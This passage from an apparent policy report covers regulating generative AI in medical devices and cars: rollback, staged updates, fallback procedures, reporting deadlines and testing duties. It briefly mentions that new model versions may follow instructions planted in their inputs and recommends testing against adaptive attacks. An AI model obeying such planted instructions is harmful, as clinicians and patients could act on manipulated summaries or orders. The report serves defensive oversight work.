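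Suppose the new model in the invented example omits the follow-up advice in 3 of 300 trials. Chance could explain the difference from the old model's zero omissions, but the vendor can no longer claim a rate of "at most 1%", because three omissions are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%. The vendor has to improve the model, run more trials or weaken the claim.

Section 515C of the same US Act lets a device maker ask FDA to authorise a plan for future changes. Once FDA agrees, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. For a generative model, the plan should include security tests and the results that would stop a release, as well as measures of clinical accuracy.

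### Rollback, fleet updates and fallback

Rollback means returning to an earlier version when an update causes harm. FDA advises against allowing it unless safety makes it absolutely necessary, because an attacker could force a device back to a version with known flaws. It suggests that the manufacturer cryptographically sign each permitted downgrade. For a generative product, a rollback should restore the earlier model together with its own prompt, filters and retrieval settings. The team should first test that combination against attacks discovered since its release.

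Rolling back a faulty version doesn't correct the summaries and orders it has already written. The hospital still has to find them, and clinicians have to review them.

A carmaker can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it in stages. Suppose an update causes one unexplained hard brake in every 10,000 drives, and a fleet of 500,000 cars makes two drives a day each. Updating every car at once would cause about 100 hard brakes a day. If the carmaker updates 1% of the fleet first, it can expect one on the first day and seven in a week, enough to notice the problem before most cars have the update. Attackers may wait until the whole fleet has the new version, so a first week without incidents is weak evidence that the update is secure. Staging also leaves most cars exposed for longer when the update fixes a flaw that attackers already use.

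Hospitals need a way to work without the assistant. The FDA recommends that manufacturers specify how well each part of a device functions after losing its connection. A hospital should decide who can switch the assistant off, and whether they can disable its writing tools while leaving search available. Staff should occasionally practise writing discharge summaries without it. If they have forgotten how, a hospital that suspects someone has manipulated the assistant may hesitate to switch it off.

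### Reporting deadlines

One incident can fall under several laws. Besides HIPAA and the device rules, EU hospitals and manufacturers may have duties under NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). These are the main deadlines:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital | Breach affecting 500 or more people | Patients and HHS | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days after discovery |
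| US hospital | Death a device may have caused | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| US device maker | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| EU device maker | Serious incident | National authority | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a serious public health threat |
| EU organisation under NIS2 | Significant cyber incident | National authority or response team | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
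| EU organisation under GDPR | Personal data breach that may put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
| Carmaker under UN Regulation 155 | Results of monitoring, including new attacks | Approval authority | At least once a year |
| Carmaker in the US | Safety defect | The road safety agency, NHTSA | 5 working days after identifying the defect |

Most of these periods start when the organisation learns of the event, before anyone knows whether an attack or an ordinary error caused it. The first person to suspect a problem should therefore record the time and preserve the logs. A first report can state that the cause is still unknown.

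### Where rules for fixed software fall short

FDA considers algorithm changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity if they don't alter the architecture, software structure or connectivity. Changing a generative model's parameters could meet those conditions, yet the new version may follow planted instructions far more often. FDA does say it will consider known security concerns for any type of change, but manufacturers should still treat every new model version as a security change.

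The standard tools for tracking software flaws have a similar weakness. The FDA recommends monitoring public vulnerability databases, but a sentence that manipulates one model may never get an entry there. A software bill of materials need not identify the training data, the system prompt or the documents in a retrieval index. Vendors can list these voluntarily, and buyers can ask them to.

The Omnibus may even discourage improvements. A manufacturer that puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. COBALT points out that the regulation doesn't define what counts as a significant change. A company might therefore keep selling an old, vulnerable model to avoid the cost of full compliance.

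### Should testing duties be stricter?

The argument for stricter duties is that buyers can't easily check a vendor's claims, while patients and other road users have no say in the purchase. A shared model can also expose many hospitals or cars to the same attack. Some basic protections still depend on a company's own diligence. Change Healthcare's remote-access portal, for example, lacked the multi-factor authentication that the proposed Security Rule would require.

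Opponents point to the cost. HHS itself estimated that the proposed Security Rule would cost about $9 billion in its first year, and Mondaq's *HIPAA Security Rule Still on Track for Finalization* describes the rule's requirements as prescriptive and strict. Hospitals already leave most of their serious security findings unfixed, so further tests could lengthen the list without making anyone safer. A slow approval process can also delay a patch. In Europe, the trade association MedTech Europe (*News AI Digital Health Newsletter*) had recommended postponing the AI Act's requirements for medical technology, which still faces two sets of rules.

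Enforcement matters as much as the wording of a rule. MeriTalk reports that the HHS inspector general found the department's HIPAA audit programme ineffective at improving cybersecurity. An annual test would also be a poor fit for a model that its vendor replaces every few months.

A narrower duty is easier to justify. If a model can alter a prescription, place an order or steer a car, regulators could require its vendor to test it against adaptive attacks before release and after every model change. Vendors would publish the results with the number of attempts and the definition of success. A tool that only drafts text could face lighter testing, but it would still need some, since a physician may act on a misleading summary. The cost would fall mainly on vendors, which can test a shared model once for many customers. Each hospital would then only need to test its own documents, permissions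 and review procedures.
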